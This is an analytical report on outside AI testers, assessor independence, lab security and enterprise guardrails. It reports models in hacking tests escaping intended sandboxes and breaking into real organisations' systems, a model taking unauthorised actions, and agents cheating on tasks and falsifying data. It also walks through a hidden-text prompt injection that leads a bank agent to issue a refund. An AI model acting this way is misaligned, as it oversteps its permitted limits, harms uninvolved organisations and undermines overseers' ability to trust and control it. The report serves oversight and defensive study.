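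Testing firms attract hackers too. In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In one, in March, a researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server, using a web application that an AI had largely written. A flaw in the application silently switched off its login check. An attacker found the site, asked one of the agents for its access key, and got it. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of AI on METR's account.

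METR was slow to notice the theft of the key because it routinely uses models heavily, and because the developer had given it free credits, so no alarming bill arrived. The key worked only on public models, and the researcher had no access to anything secret. Still, the theft came just weeks after METR published its careful rules on confidentiality. METR has since clarified its policy on keeping company credentials on outside machines.

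The incident in May came closer to exposing the labs' secrets. Someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers tried stolen passwords, sent deceptive messages to staff and used AI agents to look for flaws. Around the same time, METR accidentally left open a way to query a database of unpublished test results, which by another mistake contained some data from non-public models. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The hackers had probed that part of the system in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or taken any secret data.

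METR hired a security lead, separated its public websites from its internal systems and paid for more outside security testing. It can afford this because it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. A smaller tester with the same access might not be able to afford these measures, and a lab that uses many small testers would probably have to pay for some of their security.

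Keeping everything in-house doesn't prevent theft either. In October 2026, hackers used stolen credentials to take source code and personal data on about 1,500 people from Meta, as Kovacs reported in *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach* (2026). A lab needs to know how much extra risk a vendor adds, and a few incidents can't give a good estimate of that. But every outside firm with its own copy of a secret is another place it can be stolen from.

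A lab can avoid making that extra copy by having outsiders work on its premises, or at least on its computers. A break-in at the vendor would then reveal much less. But the outsiders may see more of the lab than they would from their own office. The lab can also watch how they work, which would make a tester less useful if their questions need to stay secret from the lab.

### When the model gets out

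Testers also have to stop the model from breaking into other people's systems. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they acted without human direction, Axios reported. They had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed.

Anthropic then searched its own records for anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and reports finding three incidents. In each, a model had broken into a real organisation's live systems during a hacking exercise. The exercises used an environment belonging to Irregular, the outside testing firm.

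Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how this happened in one of the firm's tests, which simulated a dishonest employee trying to steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular invented a name for the company and checked whether anyone was using it, but missed a little-known website with the same name. It had also left internet access on by mistake. In most runs, the model attacked the simulated company, as Irregular intended. In a handful, it went to the real website instead, exploited its flaws and got into a database. In one case, a model went to another site with a similar name and collected publicly posted login details.

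If each of Anthropic's three incidents was a single run, a reviewer who read 1,000 of the 141,006 records at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. Automated monitoring is also hard, because almost everything a model does in a hacking test looks like an attack. Irregular says that its incidents usually began hundreds of steps into a run. A simpler precaution is to block every connection except those on an approved list, which doesn't require anyone to judge whether the model's behaviour looks suspicious. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, since real attackers use the internet.

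Tight deadlines may have made mistakes more likely. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on several models. It attributes the choice of name to a human oversight and doesn't blame the deadline. Still, a lab that wants its testers to check every environment before every run has to give them enough time.

The models in these tests are also more dangerous than the ones on sale. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that its models were deliberately running without their safeguards against hacking. It also describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after staff had intentionally given it internet access. A firm that tests such models needs containment like a laboratory's for a dangerous virus, as well as the locks and passwords any supplier needs.

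A lab's reputation suffers even when the outside tester made the mistake. Risky Bulletin's headline, *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* (2026), names three labs but no testing firm. Google learned in July of three similar break-ins by its Gemini model but disclosed them only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked (Willison, 2026). Google said it had not disclosed them earlier because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as a real company.

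Anthropic could find its incidents only because someone had kept detailed records of the runs. A tester that deleted everything to protect the lab's secrets would also have deleted the evidence that a model had attacked a stranger. For dangerous tests, keeping the records under tight control, perhaps on the lab's computers, seems safer than keeping none.

### Depending on a supplier

Irregular says its faulty test involved several customers. Labs that use the same tester are exposed to the same mistakes, and they may all have to stop testing while it fixes them. This is a mild form of the last worry, that a lab could lose sovereignty, or control over its own core technology, data and release decisions.

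There is little evidence so far that labs have become dangerously dependent on outside firms. Within days of Meta's deal with Scale, Google was planning to leave Scale, and Meta stopped work with Mercor indefinitely. The supplier often depends more on the lab than the lab does on it. According to Simplify's *Scale AI*, a profile on a jobs website, Meta has promised to buy from Scale every year until 2030, and Forbes estimates that the yearly amount equals nearly half of Scale's sales.

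If a lab buys its guardrail and the vendor's system fails, the lab has to either turn customers away or serve them without the filter. The vendor might also shift its focus to other customers, as Scale partly did when it turned to enterprises and governments. These are good reasons for labs to build in-house the safeguards that run on every conversation. A test that arrives two days late does less damage than a guardrail that fails.

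Using several suppliers reduces dependence, and it also helps if a rival buys one of them. But it gives thieves more targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each vendor has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year. If the breaches are independent, the chance that at least one of four vendors has one is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^4 ≈ 7.8%.

A lab can split its training-data work evenly among four vendors. A breach at one of them then exposes only a quarter as much, and the expected loss is about the same as with one vendor. But each tester needs to use the whole model, so four testers with the same deep access bring about four times the expected loss of one. It makes more sense to give only one or two testers access to the model's private reasoning and let the rest test the model as ordinary customers would.

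Breaches at different vendors also aren't always independent. In an attack like the one on LiteLLM, four vendors that use the same free software can all lose their passwords in the same 40 minutes.

### Confidential computing

Encryption normally protects a file while it sits on a disk or travels over a network. To use the file, a computer has to decrypt it in memory, where whoever controls the machine can read it. Confidential computing uses a processor that keeps part of its memory encrypted with a key that never leaves the chip, so even the machine's owner can't read that part.

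Suppose a tester wants to put secret questions to a model, and the lab won't hand over the weights. The two sides agree on a short program that runs the questions through the model, marks the answers and outputs only a score. They load it into the protected memory of a rented machine. The chip computes a hash of the program, a long number that would change if anyone altered a single character, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. In a check called remote attestation, both sides confirm that the signature is genuine and that the hash matches the program they agreed on.

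The lab sends the key that unlocks its weights only after the check, and the tester does the same with the key that unlocks its questions. The program then produces the score without revealing the weights to the tester or the questions to the lab. Neither has to trust the owner of the machine, but both have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips, for instance by tampering with the hardware.

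Most red teaming doesn't need confidential computing to protect the weights, because testers usually send their questions to a model that stays on the lab's own computers. The secrets they take away are the model's answers and reasoning, which they need to read because a score alone wouldn't tell them why an attack had failed. Confidential computing is more useful when outsiders need to run experiments on the weights themselves, or when the lab mustn't see the questions. Anthropic evidently sees some use for the technology, as it has bought Opaque Systems, which specialises in it.

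Remote attestation wouldn't have prevented the break-ins from Irregular's tests, because it would only have confirmed that the machine was running the environment Irregular had built, including the open internet connection.

### National sovereignty

Even if a lab trusts an outside tester completely, a government may object on grounds of national sovereignty, meaning its control over who gets access to technology it considers strategic. American export rules can apply even inside the United States, because showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export to that person's country. A lab under such rules would have to check the nationality of a vendor's staff as well as the vendor's location.

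It is unclear whether the US export control directive of June 2026 on Anthropic's models kept out any particular foreign tester. METR's security policy is a small clue about such rules in general. In it, METR puts models with government restrictions on access in the same sensitive category as models without safeguards, so it had to plan for such restrictions by the end of July, but it doesn't mention excluding staff because of their nationality. The UK AI Security Institute reported its incident with Claude Mythos 5 on 4 August, so a foreign government's testers had used a recent Anthropic model, though perhaps before the directive.

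If the law bars foreigners from any use of a model, none of the technical remedies would help a foreign tester, whether they work in the lab's office or use a sealed chip. If the law covers only the weights, a foreign firm could still test the model over a connection to the lab's computers. Having several suppliers would help only if some of them were in permitted countries and had enough staff of permitted nationalities, which could be a serious limit in a field with so few specialists.

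## Can an outside assessor be independent of the lab it judges?

A lab with enough staff and computers can build almost any test an outsider could sell it, but it can't assess itself independently, because people value an independent opinion only when it comes from someone with little stake in the answer. As a working definition, an assessor is independent if it would have published the opposite conclusion had the evidence supported it.

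Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a reader is 80% confident that a new model is safe enough to release. A strict assessor passes 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. If it passes this model, the reader's confidence should rise to

(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20) = 95%.

A lenient assessor also passes 95% of safe models, but it passes 80% of unsafe ones too. Its approval should raise the reader's confidence only from 80% to 83%. An assessor that passes everything leaves that confidence at 80%, however skilled its staff are. These figures assume that the reader knows how lenient the assessor is. If the reader doesn't know, the lab benefits most from a lenient assessor that appears strict.

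An assessor can become lenient without anyone lying, because the lab decides what the assessor sees, usually has some say over what it publishes, and may also pay it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects an assessor's independence comes from a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Heavily polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the customer.

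The experiment covered 473 plants, and about half of them kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers and the state regulator changed several things at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, so a plant could not choose its auditor or punish one. Engineers from technical colleges remeasured a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched these re-checks.

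Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the true figure was 59%. Their readings clustered just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. The plants they audited responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical spread between plants), and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

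Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly where the new rules applied. This suggests that the old system caused the false reports, rather than a few dishonest auditors, who would have misreported under both. Gujarat later made random assignment its normal practice.

The experiment tested a package, so it can't show how much the common pool would have achieved without the re-checks. The re-checks may have mattered a great deal. If an auditor fakes ten readings and each has an independent 20% chance of a second measurement, the chance that nobody re-checks any of them is

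0.8^10 ≈ 11%.

An AI assessor often gives one main conclusion about a model. If only 20% of these conclusions were re-checked, the same rate as for the chimneys, a false one would have an 80% chance of not being re-checked. AI assessments would therefore need re-checks far more often.

### From chimneys to models

Random assignment also suits a market of hundreds of factories better than one with a handful of labs. Any competent auditor can measure any chimney, but an assessor may need months to learn how one lab's systems work, and much of that knowledge would be of no use at the next lab. But assessors depend more on each customer in a small market. An assessor with five equal customers loses 20% of its income when one leaves, compared with 2.5% for an auditor with forty. A common pool would therefore help AI assessors more than random assignment would, and would be easier to set up because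 only a few companies would have to pay into it.

The larger difference is what the auditor measures. In Gujarat, the auditor compared a number with a legal limit, and a second engineer could measure the same number with the same kind of instrument. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of auditing AI companies. Nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standard claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify. A model may do well on a test of its alignment only because its training taught it to game such tests.

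Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, in which the developer states specific safety claims and the assessor tries to verify or refute them. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI covers four claims: that training didn't reward a model for subverting its developers, that hard tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These claims are much easier to argue about than "the model is safe", but two honest assessors could still disagree about what the same training run rewarded.

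The experiment is a strong reason not to let an assessor's income depend on pleasing the lab. But it doesn't show that wrong conclusions about AI would fall by anything like 80%, since many of them would be honest mistakes.

### Money

OpenAI says its payments to outside assessors never depend on their results. This rules out paying for a favorable result, but not the problem in Gujarat, where auditors presumably worried mainly about getting the next year's contract.

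METR has gone much further and takes no money from AI companies. It relies on donations, including about $71 million in commitments raised over six months in 2026. METR lists foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK AI Security Institute among its supporters, along with a small contract from the European AI Office. It also refuses gifts made or directed by employees of frontier labs. This arrangement is close to Gujarat's common pool, except that the money comes from donors. Still, donors who worry about catastrophic AI risk might lose interest in an assessor that kept finding none, so any bias from this money would probably run against the labs.

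METR still accepts a lot of free model use from the companies it assesses, which is partly why it was slow to notice the theft of its access key. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. On a strict reading, nobody who tests an unreleased model is operationally independent, because the lab can switch off their access.

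Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a large consulting firm, as an evaluator. Accenture earns money by helping clients adopt AI, including Claude, so it has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation that METR doesn't have. That interest may be small next to Accenture's total revenue, but accountants were reluctant to lose many audit clients that also made up a small share of their revenue.

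Some assessors also sell products that address the problems they look for. Apollo sells software for monitoring coding agents, and one of its tasks at OpenAI is to judge whether the company's safeguards would detect a model working against the company. Finding a gap in those safeguards would help Apollo promote its software. OpenAI also considered buying another assessor, Goodfire, for more than $5 billion, according to a news report that Mowshowitz cites, but Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, though an assessor that might one day sell itself to a lab still has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

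### Access on the lab's terms

An assessor with no financial ties can still mislead people if the lab shows it only favourable evidence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model isn't enough, because the danger depends partly on the lab's monitors and procedures, which can't be assessed from the finished model alone. Apollo also argues that no test of a final version could have caught the behaviour behind the break-in at Hugging Face, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

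Assessors embedded in a lab can see more of its work. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for them in September 2026, he cited the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. A bank can't dismiss those supervisors, but Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has there. For that reason, and because METR has too few staff, he concludes that it is not a meaningful check.

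Gyges also objects that METR and Anthropic are too close. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from judging Anthropic if it had to meet the legal standard for accountants.

The objection about authority is hard to answer without a law, but METR's record is a fair reply to the objection about closeness. On 20 October 2026, METR called Anthropic's August risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", although its best guess agreed with Anthropic's that the risk was low. Two weeks later, it published a second review, which found that the same report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR will evidently criticise a lab it depends on for access, and it kept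 that access after at least the first criticism. However, a lab would be most tempted to push back against a review that threatened to stop a launch, and neither of these did.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September. The arrangements OpenAI announced in November fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

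Assessors have been open about the limits on their independence. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access. In return, Transluce can publish a list of what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. That gives OpenAI some incentive to grant requests, because readers will wonder about the reason for a refusal.

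### The right to cut and the right to delay

Under OpenAI's right to approve publications, its communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR (2026) disclosed in a note at the top. A lawyer may need to check for trade secrets, but it is harder to see why an independent assessment should need approval from people whose job is to protect the company's image.

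Labs have since begun to replace approval with narrower rights. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and a workspace in its offices. Anthropic can require certain redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), but it can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published within three weeks, tested these terms. It estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate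 other AI developers." METR could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic's reason is believable, since competitors would want to know how a lab doubled its rate of progress. But readers have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing all the evidence, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The more a lab redacts, the more readers depend on the assessor's judgement, and the more the assessor's independence matters. A second assessor could read the same unredacted evidence and say whether it agreed, much as Gujarat's engineers remeasured the same chimneys, but this would expose the lab's secrets to one more outside firm.

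The redactions were much lighter in METR's earlier exercise with four companies. METR reported that, except where the text noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Labs may be more willing to disclose evidence of misbehaviour than evidence of how they do research.

OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research are more specific about unfavourable findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo says its right to explain such limits publicly is an essential part of the pilot.

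Transluce has accepted the more serious restriction of not publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one such model. If it finds that the model deceives its users, it can't include this in its public report, but the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings.

Labs also want time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles that OpenAI published in September include such a delay. This is normal for software flaws and makes sense for a jailbreak that strangers could copy, but it makes less sense for a judgement that a model wasn't safe to release. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, so after a long delay the warning could describe a model that most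 users have already stopped using.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What the assessor sees | Who can cut or delay the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ordinary testing contracts | OpenAI offers money or free model use, and some assessors decline | Models before launch, sometimes with their private reasoning or with fewer safeguards | OpenAI must approve publication in writing |
| METR's pilot with four companies (early 2026) | METR's donors | The companies' most capable internal models, with their private reasoning | The companies chose which non-public facts METR could disclose |
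| METR at Anthropic (from October 2026) | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Internal tools, with access close to an employee's | Anthropic can require certain redactions but can't veto conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI (from November 2026) | METR's donors | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
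| Apollo Research at OpenAI (from November 2026) | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | As above, but OpenAI can't demand cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI (from December 2026) | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | A handful of models, selected tests and records of past runs | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
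| Goodfire at OpenAI (from November 2026) | – | The inner workings of models | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and will publish some findings |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest in the table because it combines outside money, broad access and a right to publish its conclusions. The same arrangement also produced the report with the largest known redactions. An assessor with broad access learns more secrets than one that sees only what customers see, and so has more to remove from its report. Broad access and full publication will therefore tend to conflict even when the lab acts in good faith.

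### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors learn a lot from a lab's employees, who know which tests the lab skipped and which results surprised it. Employees who fear for their jobs will be less forthcoming, whatever the contract with the assessor allows.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both the company's account and the researchers'.

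The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the way the company had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The two accounts may overlap. A researcher can have a duty to talk to an assessor and still send it something by a forbidden route, and OpenAI would have a legitimate interest in preventing that. Without seeing the messages and the policies that applied to them, outsiders can't tell whether the three broke a clear rule or OpenAI enforced a vague one against people it found inconvenient. OpenAI didn't cut METR off, which counts slightly in its favour. Thirteen days after the announcement, METR published the results of a three-week attack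 that had uncovered several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system.

But the effect on other employees doesn't depend on who was right. Employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can protect themselves only by telling METR less. The approved lists and formal confirmations in the November agreements could help, if they give employees a channel they know is safe. But they could also ensure that OpenAI knows who said what. An assessor might reasonably want both an approved channel and a way to hear from employees in confidence.

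### Kolter's two roles

Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter leads. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025, the committee can block a model's release. Kolter's company, Gray Swan, is paid to test OpenAI's models and competes, at least loosely, with other outside testers.

In early December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public ranking of AI agents. One of its measures is how often agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, cheating in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

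Gray Swan, whose chief scientist leads a committee that helps oversee OpenAI's safety, ranked an OpenAI model as the best behaved. Ranking the model last would have embarrassed that committee. This conflict of interest gave Gray Swan a reason to prefer one result, but it isn't evidence that the ranking is wrong.

The ranking may also simply reflect that OpenAI has become good at training agents not to cheat. Apollo, a separate organisation, had already found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan also has commercial reasons to treat the other labs well, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind both sponsor its contests, yet Google still had the worst model of the five.

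The public safeguards are modest. Kolter's two roles are on record, so readers can discount the result as they see fit, and OpenAI's policy forbids payments that depend on an assessment's outcome. Neither safeguard shows whether Kolter steps aside when OpenAI chooses a tester, when his committee weighs Gray Swan's results, or when Gray Swan chooses the scenarios for a ranking. The choice of scenarios matters because a tester can favour one model without falsifying anything, by testing what that model does well. A written rule on when Kolter must step aside would help, as would having another tester choose some of the scenarios and rerun them all. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said of METR's work at Anthropic that repeatable tests matter as well as access.

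### What the law requires

As of December 2026, labs mostly admit outside assessors voluntarily. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence earlier in the year, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but such a pledge lets each company decide whom to invite and on what terms.

European law comes closest to requiring outside assessment. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them. Developers can show that they comply by following the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to evaluate their models before release and to have qualified, independent outsiders do so too.

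A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The code suggests looking through, for example, a public call open for 20 business days. The second exception could matter a good deal because the field has so few specialists.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Even labs that signed normally choose and pay their own evaluators, as the factories did in Gujarat. Under the Act, however, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, in which case the lab would not choose the evaluator.

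California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe publicly how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A lab that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

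SB 53 also protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. An outside assessor such as METR isn't on that list, so a researcher who takes a concern to METR first can't count on this protection.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version amended after the governor signed it closely follows California's approach. It relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports, and imposes no general duty to hire an assessor. Neither state law would have changed the terms on which METR got access to Anthropic or OpenAI.

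California legislators have also considered licensing private verifiers. Under SB 813, introduced in 2025, the state would have approved organisations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have gained some protection in lawsuits. The bill stalled that year. Developers could have chosen among competing verifiers, which would have given each verifier a reason to be slightly more lenient than its rivals. The state could have revoked a careless verifier's licence, but it would have needed something like Gujarat's re-checks to discover the carelessness.

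The EU's Digital Services Act already makes the largest online platforms and search engines pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor can't take a fee that depends on the result, sell the platform other services on the same matters in the year before or after the audit, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Applied to AI labs, those rules would force an assessor like Apollo to choose between judging a lab's monitors and selling it monitoring software, but they would still let the lab choose its own assessor.

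A law that copied Gujarat would remove that freedom too. If five labs each paid $20 million a year into a common pool, a regulator could spend $100 million a year on assessors it chose. The regulator would also need the legal power to make labs give those assessors access, which would be harder to get than the money.

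## How do enterprises differ from labs as customers?

Few laws yet make a lab pay for an outside opinion, but an enterprise that puts an AI agent in front of its customers has its own reasons to pay for protection. Suppose a bank runs an agent that answers questions about accounts, updates addresses and gives small refunds. A capable model from one lab handles complaints, and a cheaper model from another lab handles routine questions. The bank has to stop the agent from:

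- telling a customer that the bank has reported him for suspected money laundering, which is a crime in many countries
- recommending a particular pension fund, because the bank has no licence to give such advice by chat
- opening the records of anyone except the customer in the conversation
- refunding more than $200 without an employee's approval
- promising a mortgage rate that the bank doesn't offer

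No lab would build the bank's rules into a general model, because other customers need the model to do what the bank forbids. A fraud investigator's agent has to open many people's records, and a licensed adviser's agent has to recommend funds. Labs train their models to refuse requests that almost nobody should make, such as a request for instructions to make a nerve agent, but the bank's rules depend on whom the agent works for and whom it is talking to.

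The bank could write its rules into the instructions that the model reads before each conversation, but Fredrikson told Latent Space that this only partly works. The model has to keep track of the rules while doing a hard task, and prompt injections tend to work by confusing it about which rules apply.

### Many buyers with different rules

| | Frontier labs | Enterprises such as the bank |
|---|---|---|
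| Number of buyers | A handful | Thousands |
| Staff expertise | Researchers who can build their own attackers and filters | Security staff who mostly know ordinary software |
| Access to weights | Full | None, if they rent the model |
| Variety of rules | One broad policy for each lab | Different for each company, and often for each agent |
| Reason for buying | To find flaws before a launch, or to get a verdict that outsiders will believe | To launch an agent, repair one that has misbehaved, or satisfy auditors |
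| Price sensitivity | Low compared with the cost of a delayed launch | High, because a guardrail adds to the cost of every request |
| Liability | Mostly for harm to strangers, where the law is unsettled | Directly to their own customers and regulators |

Enterprises have begun to watch what they spend on AI. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports that Uber used up its AI budget several months into 2026, then cut its cost per thousand model requests by almost 34% from the peak. A company that tracks the cost of each request will ask how much a guardrail adds. Kolter says it adds little, because guardrail models are much smaller than the models they monitor.

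The bank is also answerable for its agent in a way that a lab usually isn't. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The lab's test results don't relieve the bank of this responsibility, because the lab never tested the agent with the bank's instructions, payment tools and customer records. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) makes this argument in its *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to an international body of financial regulators in July 2026. AIUC is a startup that sells certificates for individual AI agents, and it discloses that interest. But the argument seems right, since a model that resists most prompt injections can still do a lot of damage if it has a tool that issues refunds without a limit.

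These differences lead vendors to sell standard products to enterprises and tailored services to labs. Suppose again that a vendor's programme costs $20 million a year, or $4 million for each of five labs, and that tailoring it to one customer costs another $300,000. Tailoring then adds only 7.5% to a lab's bill. If 1,000 enterprises share the programme, each pays $20,000, and tailoring makes the bill sixteen times as large. So the vendor can send engineers to a lab for weeks, but it needs most enterprises to set up the product themselves. A lab can also do more with tailored work, because its staff can retrain the model on what the vendor finds.

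Testing is a partial exception. Enterprises don't want the public attacking an unfinished agent, so they use Gray Swan's private contests, with perhaps 20 hand-picked attackers. A large bank might pay for such a contest, but a retailer such as a chain of garden centres probably wouldn't.

### How Cygnal checks an agent

Cygnal, Gray Swan's guardrail, is a small model that checks whether a conversation or a planned action breaks a written policy. Each customer supplies its own policy, so the same product can serve a bank and an airline.

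The bank would start by writing its rules in plain English or choosing ready-made ones, as Bifrost's documentation describes. Bifrost is a gateway, a program that passes messages between a company's systems and the models it uses. If the bank uses both labs' models through one gateway, it has to write its rules only once.

Dutta Gupta (2026), in *Gray Swan integration with TrueFoundry*, lists four points where another gateway can run checks: before a message reaches the model, after the model answers, before the agent uses a tool, and after the tool returns a result. Suppose a customer uploads a receipt with hidden text that tells the agent to refund $4,000 to somebody else's account, and the agent falls for it:

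1. The agent prepares the refund, and the gateway holds it before the payment tool runs.
2. The gateway sends the conversation and the planned refund to Cygnal.
3. Cygnal returns a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means a violation is more likely. It also lists the rules it thinks the refund would break and flags any hidden instructions it has found.
4. The gateway blocks the refund if the score is above the bank's chosen threshold. If the bank has chosen only to monitor, the gateway records the problem and lets the refund through.

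*Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, LiteLLM's guide to using Cygnal with its free software library, describes the scoring in step 3. Hackers tampered with that library in March 2026. When a bank adds a guardrail, it has to trust the security of more suppliers.

Cygnal can spot an injection in incoming text, but Fredrikson thinks what the agent plans to do matters more. If the agent reads the hidden instruction and ignores it, the bank has no reason to cut off the customer mid-complaint. The bank should intervene only when the agent is about to break a rule.

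Choosing the threshold is hard because violations are rare. Say the agent plans 100,000 actions a day and 20 of them break a rule. A guardrail that catches 90% of violations and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless actions would stop 18 bad actions and about 500 good ones. The bank might accept that for refunds, where an employee can review each blocked payment, but not for ordinary answers. A sensible bank would probably monitor for a few weeks before blocking anything.

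Some of the bank's rules don't need an AI guardrail. A line of ordinary code can enforce the $200 limit, and the bank can refuse the agent permission to open other customers' records. Kolter says Cygnal suits rules that are too vague to write as access restrictions. The ban on pension advice is one, because "many people your age hold more shares" may or may not count as advice. Fredrikson likewise said that an agent in a bank needs system-level limits on what it can reach, with Cygnal as an extra layer. A guardrail therefore has less to do in a bank with well-designed permissions.

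### Would the bank rather buy from a lab?

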